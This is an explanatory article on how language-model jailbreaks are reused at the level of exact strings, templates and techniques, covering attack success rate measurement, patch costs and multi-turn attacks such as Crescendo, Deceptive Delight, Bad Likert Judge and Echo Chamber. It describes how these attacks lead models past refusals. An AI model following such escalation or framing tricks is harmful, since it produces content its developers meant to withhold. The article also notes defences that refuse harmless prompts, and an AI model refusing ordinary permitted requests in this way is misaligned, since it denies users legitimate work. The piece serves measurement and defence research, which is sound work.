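# Technique-Level and String-Level Reuse of Language Model Jailbreaks

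## What can be reused in a jailbreak: wording, template or technique

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, people have reused jailbreaks by copying a prompt word for word from a forum or by writing their own version of the idea behind it. Developers patch jailbreaks by adding a filter, retraining the model or changing the interface so that the attack stops working. Security researchers commonly think that patches stop the copied wording but not the idea. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as the same jailbreak.

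### Refusal, exploit and payload

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of internet writing. At that stage nothing stops it from continuing harmful text too, and developers add refusal later. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) sorts the ways of enforcing a rule by where they act. Developers can train the model further on examples of safe and unsafe answers, detect or rewrite suspicious prompts before the model reads them, or check answers before the user sees them. Commercial developers combine these methods. In July 2026 Anthropic listed safety training, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. A business that builds on someone else's model usually adds a system prompt,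 a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

A prompt that gets through these layers has two parts. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of how jailbreak prompts changed during 2023, write a malicious prompt as

x = e ∥ p

where e is the exploit, the text that gets a request past refusal, p is the payload, the forbidden request itself, and the bars mean that the two stand joined in one prompt. The payload is whatever a particular user happens to want. The exploit can serve many users, so it is the part worth sharing.

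Piet and colleagues also built a test that separates the exploit in a suspicious prompt from its payload. A language model removes the payload, and the test replaces it with ten other harmful requests, one at a time, each asking for a different type of harm. If the answers show at least five types of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak. Sometimes the target model ignores the new requests and keeps answering the original one. All ten answers then show the same type of harm, and the prompt fails the test because its exploit works for only one request.

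MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, draws a similar distinction. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) separates hazards (the harmful content or outcome) from attacks (the mechanism that produces it), since one attack can serve many hazards and many attacks can lead to the same hazard.

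A jailbreak that puts a fixed text before the request can be described as two texts joined together. This description fits badly when the attack changes the request itself, for instance by putting it into the past tense or into code, because the prompt then has no separate exploit text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general notation. It defines an attack instance as a transformation τ that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′, and a jailbreaking method as a process that produces a set of such transformations. Someone who understands the method can therefore produce new transformations, rather than having only the single τ that comes with a copied prompt.

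### The levels of reuse

A harmless example shows what lies between copying a jailbreak and understanding it. Kim and colleagues tested defences on models whose only rule was never to produce the word "purple". Suppose a paint shop gives its chatbot the same rule in a system prompt. The payload is then any question whose natural answer contains the word, such as what red and blue make when mixed. Suppose also that a customer gets the chatbot to say the word by asking it to play a comedy character who has never heard of the shop.

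The most literal form of reuse is to copy the string, the exact text of that customer's message. Anyone can paste it in without knowing why it works, but it can only be used to ask about red and blue. Replacing the question with a slot turns the message into a template, a fixed text that takes a different request each time, so the next customer can ask about amethysts or aubergines. Many of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected were templates in which the user only has to overwrite a placeholder at the end.

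Copied prompts soon change as users edit them. One user renames the character, while another drops a sentence or misspells a word. The resulting near variants share most of their surface form, meaning the visible features of a prompt, such as its words, format and length. A filter that looks for the exact message misses these variants, but one that measures similarity may well catch them.

A customer who has never seen the message, but has heard that the chatbot stops following the rule when it plays a part, can still write a radio advert in French with a talkative painter in it. This prompt may share no sentence with the original. The second customer has reused the first one's technique, meaning the idea or procedure behind a jailbreak, which people can carry out in many different wordings.

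The technique relies on a tendency of the model, in this case its readiness to continue a fiction that a user has started, even when the fiction conflicts with a rule. This tendency is part of the model, so people don't pass it on to one another. The shop probably wants to keep it, because it also helps with harmless requests such as a birthday poem about paint. Other techniques can exploit the same tendency.

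### Search and packaging

A jailbreak technique can be a way to frame a request, like the comedy trick, or a way to search for a prompt. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) label 30 attacks by both framing and search method.

Fang and colleagues' search axis classifies attacks by how they arrive at a prompt. A single-pass attack writes only one prompt. A sampling attack draws many random variants and keeps one that works. A stateful attack uses its own history or store of strategies without consulting the target, while a victim-in-the-loop attack rewrites its prompt in response to the target's answers and is therefore adaptive. Their carrier axis classifies attacks by how the prompt packages the request. The attacker may rephrase it, wrap it in a story, role or document, cast it as code or an equation,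 scramble it so that the model has to reconstruct it, or combine several of these from a pool.

Every attack has a place on both axes, but the idea worth reusing often belongs to only one. Sixteen of the 30 attacks are single-pass, and these rely almost entirely on packaging. DeepInception, from 2023, is one of them. It puts the request inside an invented scene, and reusing it means writing another scene. PAIR, from the same year, also wraps its requests in a context, but its main idea is a loop that tries a prompt and uses the reply to revise it. Reusing PAIR means running the loop again, which may produce prompts that look nothing like last year's. In the paint shop, a customer who keeps rewording the question in response to each refusal is also using a technique, though it isn't tied to any particular message. A patch aimed at the prompts such a search has already produced doesn't stop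 anyone from running the search again.

### Universal and transferable

People easily confuse universal jailbreaks, which work for many different payloads on one model, with transferable jailbreaks, which work on several different models. The comedy template is universal if it gets the chatbot to say the word whatever the customer asks about. It is transferable if it also works on a rival shop's chatbot that has the same rule but runs on another company's model. Neither property implies the other. One attack in Fang and colleagues' set succeeded on every request with one model and on none with another.

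"Universal" can describe either a string or a technique, and the two claims need different evidence. Piet and colleagues use the word for a fixed text that can be combined with any payload. Anthropic, in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, uses "universality" for the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique can therefore be universal in Anthropic's sense even if each task needs its own prompt.

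### Attack success rate

Most of the evidence on reuse is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful jailbreaks. The choice between attempts and requests can change the figure greatly. If a tester tries each of ten requests twenty times and ten of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per request, where one success is enough, is 10% if all ten successes fell on the same request and 100% if each request had one.

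Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that gave the methods unequal numbers of tries. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one on the same model, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had only one. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Part of that figure reflects a weak test set, since they judged many of the requests hardly harmful. Still, a jailbreak's success rate over the best of 50 tries needs to be compared with the rate from sending the plain request 50 times.

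Judges add errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Put α at zero and the measured rate equals FPR. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failures thus gives a completely dead attack a success rate of 5% by attempt, and of about 64% by request over twenty attempts if the errors are independent.

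Researchers also define success differently. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published success rates. One reason they give is that success may mean the absence of an explicit refusal, a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. They also send every request without a jailbreak first, to measure what the attack adds. Across eight models with public weights, 11.08% of answers were unsafe without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one.

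### How long each level lives

A string has stopped working on a given model when replaying it unchanged no longer succeeds more often than sending the bare payload. This is easy to check if the tester fixes the number of tries and the judge. The same criterion applies to a template, though a template may fail for some payloads and still work for others. A family of near variants has stopped working when small edits no longer make a blocked template work again.

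A technique no longer works when an attacker can't find a successful new wording with reasonable effort. The definition needs a limit on effort because almost any technique will eventually succeed given unlimited tries. Anthropic's draft scale has two criteria that help describe this effort. "Ease of weaponization" covers the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack, and "discoverability" covers how easily an attacker can learn of the technique.

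Kim and colleagues measured how much harder one technique became to reuse after a model was trained to resist it. The technique was an automated search for a suffix, a run of odd characters that makes the model say "purple" when added to a question. Against an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the search found a working suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments) in 100 steps. After the model was trained not to say the word, the search needed about 100 tokens and 500 steps. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on ten of the suffixes as well, and it avoided the word on every test question when they tried ten other suffixes made for its earlier version. But the technique still worked when they ran a new search against the retrained model, this time with 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. With the resulting suffix, the model avoided the word on only 8.7% of questions. The search requires full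 access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

A few dozen replays can settle whether a string still works, but the claim that a technique no longer works covers every wording within a budget, including those nobody has tried. A single success refutes that claim, and a failed attempt mostly reflects how hard the tester looked. Kim and colleagues make the same point about defences when they treat a defence's success against any one attack as an upper bound on its strength.

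### When two attacks share a technique

To claim that a technique has survived, we have to judge whether a prompt that works today uses the same technique as one that worked last year. It is not always clear how much a variant can change before it counts as a different technique. The French radio advert seems to reuse the comedy trick. A request for a dictionary entry from an imaginary country is harder to classify, because it is still fiction but no one plays a part in it.

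Researchers group jailbreaks in different ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), based on a red-teaming challenge, lists seven families of jailbreak strategy. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew its tactics from real chatbot conversations and merged those whose descriptions a program scored as similar. It used a cut-off of 0.75, and a different cut-off could have produced a different number of tactics. Fang and colleagues classify attacks on two axes and give PAIR and four other attacks the same two labels, victim-in-the-loop search and a contextual wrapper, although the five attacks come from separate papers.

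Rewording a jailbreak can change how it is classified. In their February taxonomy, Maple and colleagues count paraphrase and character-level edits that keep a request's meaning as a separate type of attack. If someone misspells half of an old role-play template and it gets past a filter, the prompt could be labelled as role-play or as a character-level edit. Maple and colleagues give each prompt exactly one category, based on the dominant mechanism that gets it past the safeguards, and leave out prompts where no mechanism clearly dominates. This makes the labels consistent but may exclude much of what attackers write, since most of the red-team conversations in *Guarding the Guardrails* carried several technique labels.

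How broadly a technique is defined can determine how long it appears to last. If "role-play" covers every prompt with a fictional element, some role-play prompt will probably always work on some model, and the technique will seem never to stop working. Defined narrowly enough, as one character in one kind of scene, role-play lasts hardly longer than its template. A fair comparison of how long techniques and templates last therefore has to fix the definition before anyone checks which prompts still work.

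## Why a technique might outlast its wording

People usually expect a technique to outlast its wording because developers patch prompts they have seen, while attackers can write new ones. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) states the common view in general terms, that vendors' updates make any particular jailbreak less effective but the underlying vulnerability to sufficiently adversarial input persists. This compares individual strings with the underlying vulnerability and does not address techniques. A model could remain vulnerable to some input even if every known technique eventually stopped working on it.

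### Two reasons why safety training fails

The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why models answer harmful requests despite their safety training.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One attack in the paper tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. Training penalises a model for refusing a harmless instruction like that, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase. With this attack, GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests. The figure fell to 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, so the effect depended on the opening expressing agreement.

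Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on, this is roughly

reward − β × (departure from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where the reward scores the answer and β and γ are weights. Even during safety training, then, the model trades refusals off against staying close to what it was before. More data or a larger model doesn't remove that trade-off.

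The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in a common computer encoding and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to techniques that fail on a weaker one.

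Neither reason depends on a particular prompt, so someone who understands them can write new prompts. Wei and colleagues built most of their 30 attacks this way. They also remark that the principles that worked on GPT-3 still worked on GPT-4, even where specific prompts needed changing. This is an early version of the claim that techniques outlast strings, but they made it in passing and did not measure it.

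Their results for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 fit the claim less well than one might expect. Anthropic had apparently trained this model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed on it, including popular ones that worked on GPT-4. The training seems to have stopped the whole technique, at least in the versions they tried. The model was still easy to jailbreak in other ways, since for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

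Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of these commercial models, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said the causes of such failures were not sufficiently understood.

### The surface-form argument

Mismatched generalization can affect a patch as well as the original safety training. A developer learns of a jailbreak through particular prompts, which may come from user logs, a forum or its own testers. It then trains the model to refuse them or trains a classifier to flag them. This training generalises a little, so the patch also blocks prompts that resemble the examples. If the model or classifier has mainly learned the examples' words, format and length, the patch blocks close variants and little else.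 Other wordings that worked before the patch, such as those in a different format or language, still work.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, used adapted versions of published jailbreaks instead of exact copies. The researchers expected providers to have patched widely circulated prompts but not the mechanisms behind them. They did not run the original prompts for comparison.

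The argument assumes that training picks up surface form. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on requests from the collections used in training, but they recognised at most 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections, and in one case none. On familiar data, a much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

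Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests with harmless content but kept the grammar, so a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When they paraphrased the same requests, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how the harmful requests in their training data were phrased. However, none of these requests included a jailbreak, and a commercial developer's classifier may well generalise better than a small probe.

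Developers can also train a model to respond the same way regardless of a request's surface form. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, since the request stays the same but its packaging changes the answer. It trains the model to refuse the packaged request as it would the plain one. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a correction to a model's activations, derived from one class of jailbreak, often stopped other classes too. The surface-form argument therefore describes a common weakness of patches, but how far it applies to a given patch has to be tested.

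### What a patch does to the cost of an attack

A patch can stop a string and hardly affect its technique. For example, suppose a technique has 1,000 wordings, all equally easy to write and try, and 400 of them work. An attacker who picks one at random each time succeeds with probability 0.4 and needs 1/0.4, or 2.5, attempts on average.

Now suppose the developer blocks one working string that someone has posted online. Anyone who copies it fails every time, but the other 399 still work, and the average rises only to 2.506 attempts. Blocking 200 of the working wordings raises the average to 5. The attacker faces a real obstacle only when very few working wordings are left. With 4 remaining, the average is 250 attempts, or about 200 if the attacker never tries the same wording twice.

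Real attackers choose their techniques deliberately. Timm and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations against Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, and 63 worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one area of harm. An experienced tester put together another 500, of which 385 met the same threshold. Random choice therefore took about 16 attempts per success and the expert took 1.3, so a patch can leave a technique needing many attempts from a novice but still only a few from someone with experience.

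The example also counts every working wording separately, although many may be small variations on one another. Timm and colleagues correct for this in their cost estimates. They define the overlap ρ of two jailbreaks as the number of building blocks they share, divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out blocks common to all candidates. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is then

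N = (Σᵤ wᵤ)² / Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ

where wᵤ is the probability that jailbreak u passes their tests. Ten equally reliable jailbreaks with nothing in common count as ten. If each pair has an overlap of one half, they count as 100/55, or about 1.8, and the estimated cost of finding one is 5.5 times higher. For an attacker who draws at random, similarity wouldn't actually change the wait for the first success. It matters more once the developer responds, because a filter that recognises one of ten similar prompts may catch the other nine.

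### Many strings outlive one

Techniques could outlast strings even if patches had nothing to do with wording. A technique counts as working as long as any of its wordings works, and in a large group, some wording will usually last longer than a typical one.

Suppose each string has an even chance of surviving any given month. A single string then lasts five months with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Among 20 independent strings, the probability that at least one lasts that long is

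1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 47%

This holds whatever the patches target. A developer that blocked prompts by lottery would produce the same result.

Different versions of one technique can succeed on different requests even when the model has not been patched. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran three versions of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each reply, on 100 harmful requests to the small model Mistral-7B. The versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%. If their successes had been independent, at least one would have succeeded on about 93%. The versions therefore failed on largely different requests, although running three versions also allows three times as many tries as running one.

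It is harder to believe that the strings fail independently over time. If one filter update blocks all 20 together, the group lasts no longer than a single string, and the 47% falls back to 3%. Strings that share a technique probably also share some surface form, which makes joint failure more likely than the calculation assumes.

Even if the strings fail independently, the advantage grows slowly with the size of the group. On average, the single string stops working after 2 months and the last of the 20 after 5.7. Each further doubling of the group adds only about a month, and it would take almost 12 million strings to have an even chance that at least one survives for two years. If group size is the whole explanation, a technique should last no longer than the same number of unrelated strings, each as durable as the technique's own wordings. Longer survival would have to come from something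 the wordings share.

### Techniques get more attempts

The apparent difference may also come from the way researchers test. They usually replay an old string once or a few times, but when they test a technique, they often write many prompts and revise them based on the model's answers, as in adaptive attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar imbalance in published comparisons of attacks.

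Suppose a patch cuts the success rate per attempt from 40% to 5% for the old string and for new wordings alike. A tester who replays the old string once per request will see that drop and conclude that the patch worked. A tester who tries 50 new wordings per request will succeed at least once on about 92% of requests (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), if the attempts are independent, and will conclude that the technique survived, even though the patch affected the old string and the new wordings equally.

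Feedback gives techniques a further advantage. In the experiment on Mistral-7B, the best version of PAIR succeeded on 24% of requests after one round and 69% after three. Three independent attempts, each with a 24% success rate, would have reached at most 56%, so revising the prompt probably helped more than extra tries alone would have.

If unequal testing explains the difference, the difference should disappear when the old string and the new wordings get the same number of attempts. Feedback is harder to equalise, because a string revised in response to feedback is no longer the same string. A fair test could compare the old string with new wordings written in advance, and measure the effect of revision separately.

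### Removing a technique can cost users something

A developer may know how to stop a technique but leave it partly open, because it exploits behaviour that users want and that the developer doesn't want to restrict. People expect a chatbot to follow instructions about the form of an answer, to continue a story and to stay consistent with what it said earlier. This explanation follows from competing objectives, whereas the surface-form argument follows from mismatched generalization.

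Claude v1.3 may have lost some usefulness in resisting role-play attacks so well, because it also refused a harmless control request presented in the same way. The paint shop could likewise stop the comedy trick by having its chatbot refuse all fiction, but the chatbot would then also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a birthday poem.

Ordinary performance tests can miss a defence's tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured this tendency in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes, using harmless prompts designed to look unsafe. Two existing defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks on average, but they raised the refusal rate on the unsafe-looking prompts by 8 and 16 percentage points. The paper's own method raised it by only about 3 points, from 12.2% to 15.6%, so the increase depends on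 the defence as well as on the technique.

Refusals of harmless prompts don't always mean that a technique depends on useful behaviour. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that superficial cues, such as safety-related keywords, often trigger them. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. A filter that relies on such cues both misses rewordings and annoys ordinary users, and a better filter could reduce both problems. Developers may also be able to separate a useful ability from its misuse. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, exploits a model's ability to learn from examples. Earlier work found that further training only raised the number of examples needed, but *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025)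 reports that training also substantially weakened the effect of adding more examples.

If techniques last because the behaviour they exploit is useful, those that exploit widely used behaviour should last longer than those that exploit a quirk, such as a model's reaction to a run of odd characters, even when developers know both equally well. A patch that stops a technique that exploits widely used behaviour should also make the model refuse more harmless requests that rely on that behaviour.

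### The cost of the next working prompt

These explanations could all be true at once, and each is consistent with the fact that some role-play prompt still works today. A more discriminating test would measure how much harder a patch makes it to find the next working prompt.

*TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that run over several turns of conversation, offers a suitable measure. It defines the cost per successful jailbreak as

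c = b / ASR

where b is the average effort spent on each request, counting failures, and ASR is the attack success rate by request. *TRACE* divides this cost by the cost against an undefended model. To judge a patch, one can divide the cost after it by the cost before it:

R = c(after) / c(before)

In the example with 1,000 wordings, R is 1.0025 when the developer blocks one string, 2 when it blocks 200, and 100 when only 4 still work. For someone who can only replay the blocked string, the effort required has no upper limit.

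If techniques outlast strings, then after a patch has stopped a published string, R for new wordings of the same technique should stay close to 1. A value of 2 would mean that the patch had some effect on the technique but left it easy to use. A value of 100 would be strong evidence against the claim that techniques outlast strings, even if a determined attacker could still get through.

Testers need to define the technique in advance and keep the requests, judge, effort limit and access to feedback the same before and after the patch. They should also use new wordings at each stage. Otherwise the test may only find survivors from an old collection, and some prompts in any large collection are expected to survive. If the surface-form argument is right, R should be high for new wordings that resemble the patched prompts and fall towards 1 as the resemblance decreases. A patch that detects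 the technique should raise R for both similar and dissimilar wordings. Testers also need to send harmless requests that use the same behaviour, to check whether a high R comes with more refusals for ordinary users.

When no new wording works, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues handle this case with a statistical bound called the rule of three. If 1,000 independently chosen wordings all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, or an average of at least about 333 attempts per success. The bound holds only for wordings chosen in the same way, and a more skilled attacker may find a working one sooner.

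## Multi-turn escalation

An attacker can spread a jailbreak over a conversation in which no single message asks for anything forbidden. Such attacks leave little text to copy or block, so if techniques outlast strings anywhere, they should do so here. The best-known example is Crescendo, which three Microsoft researchers disclosed in April 2024 and published at USENIX Security in 2025.

### How Crescendo works

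*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attack that opens with a harmless question on a subject close to the forbidden one. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers back to what the model has just written, instead of naming the goal. The model keeps extending its own text until it produces something it would have refused to write at the outset. The paper compares this with the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

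Crescendo has no fixed string because each message depends on the reply before it, and models answer differently from one conversation to the next. A message that refers to part of an earlier answer makes little sense if the model gave a different answer. People can instead share the procedure, or a program that carries it out.

A filter that screens one message at a time also has little to detect, because each message looks like an ordinary follow-up question and the harmful content first appears in the model's answers. To detect the attack, a filter has to screen those answers or the whole conversation.

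Russinovich and colleagues measured how much the earlier messages matter on Llama 2 70B, whose probabilities they could read directly. They used a sequence of three messages with a mild goal, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Their proxy for success was the probability that the model would begin its answer with a word of agreement. For the last message, this probability was 99.9% after both earlier messages and 17.3% when they left out the first. It fell below 1% when they reworded the last message to name the swear word instead of referring back to it.

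They also gave the model its own previous answer one sentence at a time. The probability of agreement generally rose as the answer grew, and it still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. A filter could not have stopped this attack by blocking one key sentence. However, the experiment covers only one mild task on one model.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that Crescendo may work because the full conversation keeps the model's internal activations in a region associated with harmless requests, so the model doesn't refuse. Crescendo also got past circuit breakers, a defence that acts on such activations and works against single prompts.

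### What the Microsoft team measured

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. They made up to four attempts per task and succeeded in 69 of the 70 task-model combinations, though in two of these the output triggered a filter.

They then automated the attack with a tool called Crescendomation. GPT-4 writes each message after reading the target's latest reply, and separate GPT-4 calls judge whether the target has refused or complied. After a refusal, the tool deletes its question from the conversation and tries another. Each run had a limit of ten rounds and ten deleted questions, and counted as a success if the judge accepted at least one answer.

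The main comparison used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The researchers ran most attacks ten times per request and reported the average success rate per run and the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded. They ran Chain of Attack with its default settings instead. Chain of Attack and the Contextual Interaction Attack are earlier attacks that use several messages.

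| Attack | GPT-4, per run | GPT-4, per request | Gemini Pro, per run | Gemini Pro, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Russinovich and colleagues report Crescendo's lead as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro, dividing the gap by Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, the lead per run is 16–34 on GPT-4 and 40–59 on Gemini Pro. Counted by request, Crescendo's lead over the next-best attack is much smaller, at 12 points on GPT-4 and 8 on Gemini Pro. On another 100 requests from the HarmBench test set, Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of runs on GPT-4, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking.

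In a test of 15 tasks on five models, the attack's fastest successful run took fewer than five turns for most tasks. That run was the fastest of ten, so a typical conversation was probably longer. In 13 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the fastest run needed only one message, so it involved no escalation. Most of these were misinformation tasks, which the models may hardly have guarded against.

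To compare copying a conversation with repeating the technique, researchers took messages that had worked on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, even when a message referred to an answer that the new model had not given. The copied messages still worked for most tasks. They succeeded at least 90% of the time for one piece of political misinformation, but almost always failed for a sexually explicit scene and an extremist manifesto. A Crescendo conversation can therefore be reused as a string, though conversations written for the target model worked better overall. The experiment tested the copied messages on different models, not on a model patched against them, so it can't show how long such a string keeps working once a developer has seen it.

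The team told five companies about Crescendo three months before publication, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters. The team also suggested using Crescendomation's conversations as training data for a defence. In *Crescendo*, a retrospective from July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they still knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) had reported somewhat more hopeful results, with a language model acting as a guardrail showing promise against multi-turn attacks if it was capable enough to follow them.

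### Later attacks that build up context

Security companies soon disclosed other multi-turn attacks. *Deceptive Delight*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes one that takes only two or three messages. The attacker asks for a story that connects a forbidden topic with harmless ones, then asks for more detail. Unit 42 believes the harmless topics distract the model, but did not test this explanation separately.

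Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics and five versions of the attack for each, then ran every version five times on each of eight unnamed models, for a total of 8,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 64.6% of attempts, compared with 5.8% when the team simply asked about the topic. A successful answer had to score at least 3 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality. The team had switched off the content filters, so the rates reflect the models' own training rather than the products most people use.

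Unit 42's next attack, *Bad Likert Judge*, exploits a model's ability to recognise harmful text. The attacker asks the model to grade texts for harmfulness on a Likert scale, a rating scale common in surveys, and then to write an example for each grade. The example with the highest grade may contain the forbidden content, and the attacker can ask for more detail in one or two further messages.

Unit 42 tried this on 1,440 cases and six unnamed models. It gives the average gain over plain requests as more than 60% in one place and over 75 percentage points in another. Excluding attempts to extract a system prompt, which failed on five of the six models, the success rates for the individual models average roughly 75% with the technique and 12% without it. The gain is therefore a little over 60 points, and the 75 seems to be the success rate itself. Unit 42 also reports that content filters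 reduced success by 89.2 percentage points. No model's success rate was that high before filtering, so the figure is presumably a proportional reduction.

NeuralTrust, another security company, disclosed the Echo Chamber attack in June 2025. The attacker plants hints that imply the goal without stating it, lets the model fill in what is missing, and then asks it to expand on the parts of its answer closest to the goal (Alobaid, 2025). Alobaid reported success rates above 90% in four categories of harm, about 80% in two and above 40% in the other two, mostly within three turns. The categories came from the Crescendo work. It is unclear how many models these rates cover, because the summary lists five and the test description mentions two.

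*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, January 2026) reported a fuller test, trying three attacks on 12 AdvBench tasks and seven models from OpenAI and Google. Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of cases, Crescendo in 28.6%, and DAN, a role-play prompt shared widely online, in 9.5%. DAN failed on every task with the OpenAI models.

The techniques' advantage over the string may partly reflect the attack format, since DAN was a single fixed message, while the other two attacks could respond to the target's answers over several turns. Echo Chamber's lead over Crescendo is also uncertain, because 12 tasks and seven models give only 84 combinations, and the company that invented Echo Chamber ran its competitor's attack. Crescendo did better in one of the four categories, fraud and manipulation, with 66.7% against Echo Chamber's 50.0%.

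### One technique or several

All four attacks use a conversation to make a forbidden answer look like the next step in a task the model has already begun. Unit 42 and NeuralTrust both group their attacks with Crescendo, and Alobaid and colleagues expect the same defences to help against Crescendo and Echo Chamber. These two are especially hard to separate because Alobaid and colleagues sometimes use Crescendo to finish an Echo Chamber conversation that stalls close to its goal.

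The attacks differ, however, in where the forbidden subject first appears. In Crescendo and Echo Chamber, the attacker tries not to state the goal. In Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge, the attacker brings up the subject in the first message but disguises the purpose as a story or a grading exercise. A filter that reads one message at a time is more likely to catch these last two.

These attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to respond to the model. In Crescendo and Echo Chamber, the attacker has to read each reply. Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge follow a set plan, so an attacker could write the messages in advance as templates with a slot for the topic. In Fang and colleagues' terms, the reusable idea in Crescendo is mostly in the search, while in Deceptive Delight it is in the packaging.

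Crescendo and Echo Chamber can therefore reasonably be treated as versions of one technique, adaptive escalation. Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge are better treated as separate techniques, since one uses a story, the other uses a grading scale, and they have little in common beyond the number of messages. The broader label "multi-turn attack" would cover all four, but like a very broad definition of role-play, it would make the technique look almost impossible to stop.

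Experiments with the components of these attacks support a narrow definition. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) split five multi-turn attacks into components, such as writing the next message, revising a failed message and deciding when to start again. Replacing Crescendo's message writing with another attack's lowered its success rate substantially, while the other components mattered less. They then combined Crescendo's message writing with the revision and control rules of X-Teaming, an attack in which several cooperating models plan and carry out the conversation. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. Crescendo thus seems to work mainly because of how it writes each message, and an attacker can reuse that part inside a different attack.

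A more direct test would be to train a model to resist Crescendo alone and then try the other three attacks on it. If Echo Chamber stopped working but Bad Likert Judge still worked, the grouping proposed here would be about right.

### Extra turns and extra attempts

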